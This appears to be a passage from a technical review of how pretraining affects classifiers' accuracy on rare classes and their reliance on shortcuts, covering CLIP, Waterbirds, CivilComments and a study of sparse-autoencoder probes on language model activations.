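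The two sets of networks also had different designs, and CLIP's pretraining data probably included many pictures of the "rare" objects. CLIP's advantage was less dependable for iNaturalist's rare species. Networks trained from scratch reached 67% to 73% accuracy on them, while two ways of adapting CLIP reached about 81% and a third reached 61%. A hospital's rare disease may be more like an obscure species than an everyday object, so the advantage may be less dependable there too.

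Pretraining may also reduce reliance on shortcuts. Li and colleagues trained networks from scratch on Waterbirds, balancing the classes, and got a worst-group accuracy of 31.6%. LaBonte and colleagues got 81.1% by fine-tuning pretrained networks with a form of class balancing. The experiments differ in other ways, but the gap is so large that pretraining is a likely cause. A network that can already recognise birds is less likely to rely on the water in the background to classify them.

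For text, the evidence is mixed. Kasa and colleagues compared pretrained models with models of similar size trained only on CivilComments. Pretraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy slightly, from 42.2% to 44.8%. For the method that predicts the text and then the label, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 54.0% to 40.6%. Average accuracy hardly changed in either case. The study used a single random seed, so small differences are weak evidence.

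Even with good features, the classifier has to learn which ones to use from only a few examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests a way to make this easier for probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. A sparse autoencoder converts those activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts. If one is active when a text mentions a living room, a probe for that concept should need very few examples.

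The study covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, with 2 to 1,024 training examples and 5% to 95% positives. For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then checked whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the candidates improved test results. On average, adding the probes made no meaningful difference at any sample size or class ratio.

A likely reason is that the probes keep the 16 or 128 features, out of 16,000 to a million, whose averages differ most between the classes. With ten positives and 16,000 independent features, the earlier approximation for class averages puts the largest chance difference at about 1.3 standard deviations. Real autoencoder features are neither independent nor bell-shaped, but with so many candidates, the probes can easily select features that differ only by chance.

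Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight tasks on altered data, such as text in another language. Ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations often generalised better than the sparse-autoencoder probes. One advantage of the sparse-autoencoder probes is that people can read descriptions of their features and remove suspicious ones. For each of three tasks, a language model ranked eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC of two of the probes, by 0.024 and 0.052. The third task seemed to need all eight features.

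These experiments compare ways of using a pretrained model, so they do not show how many fewer positive examples a classifier needs with pretraining. Measuring that would require training with and without pretraining at several values of n, on a task where the shortcut is known.

Pretrained features can also include the shortcut. Hackstein and Bender's networks were pretrained on ImageNet and still relied partly on the hospital cue. In a mammography study by Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, the pretrained features revealed which collection an image came from.
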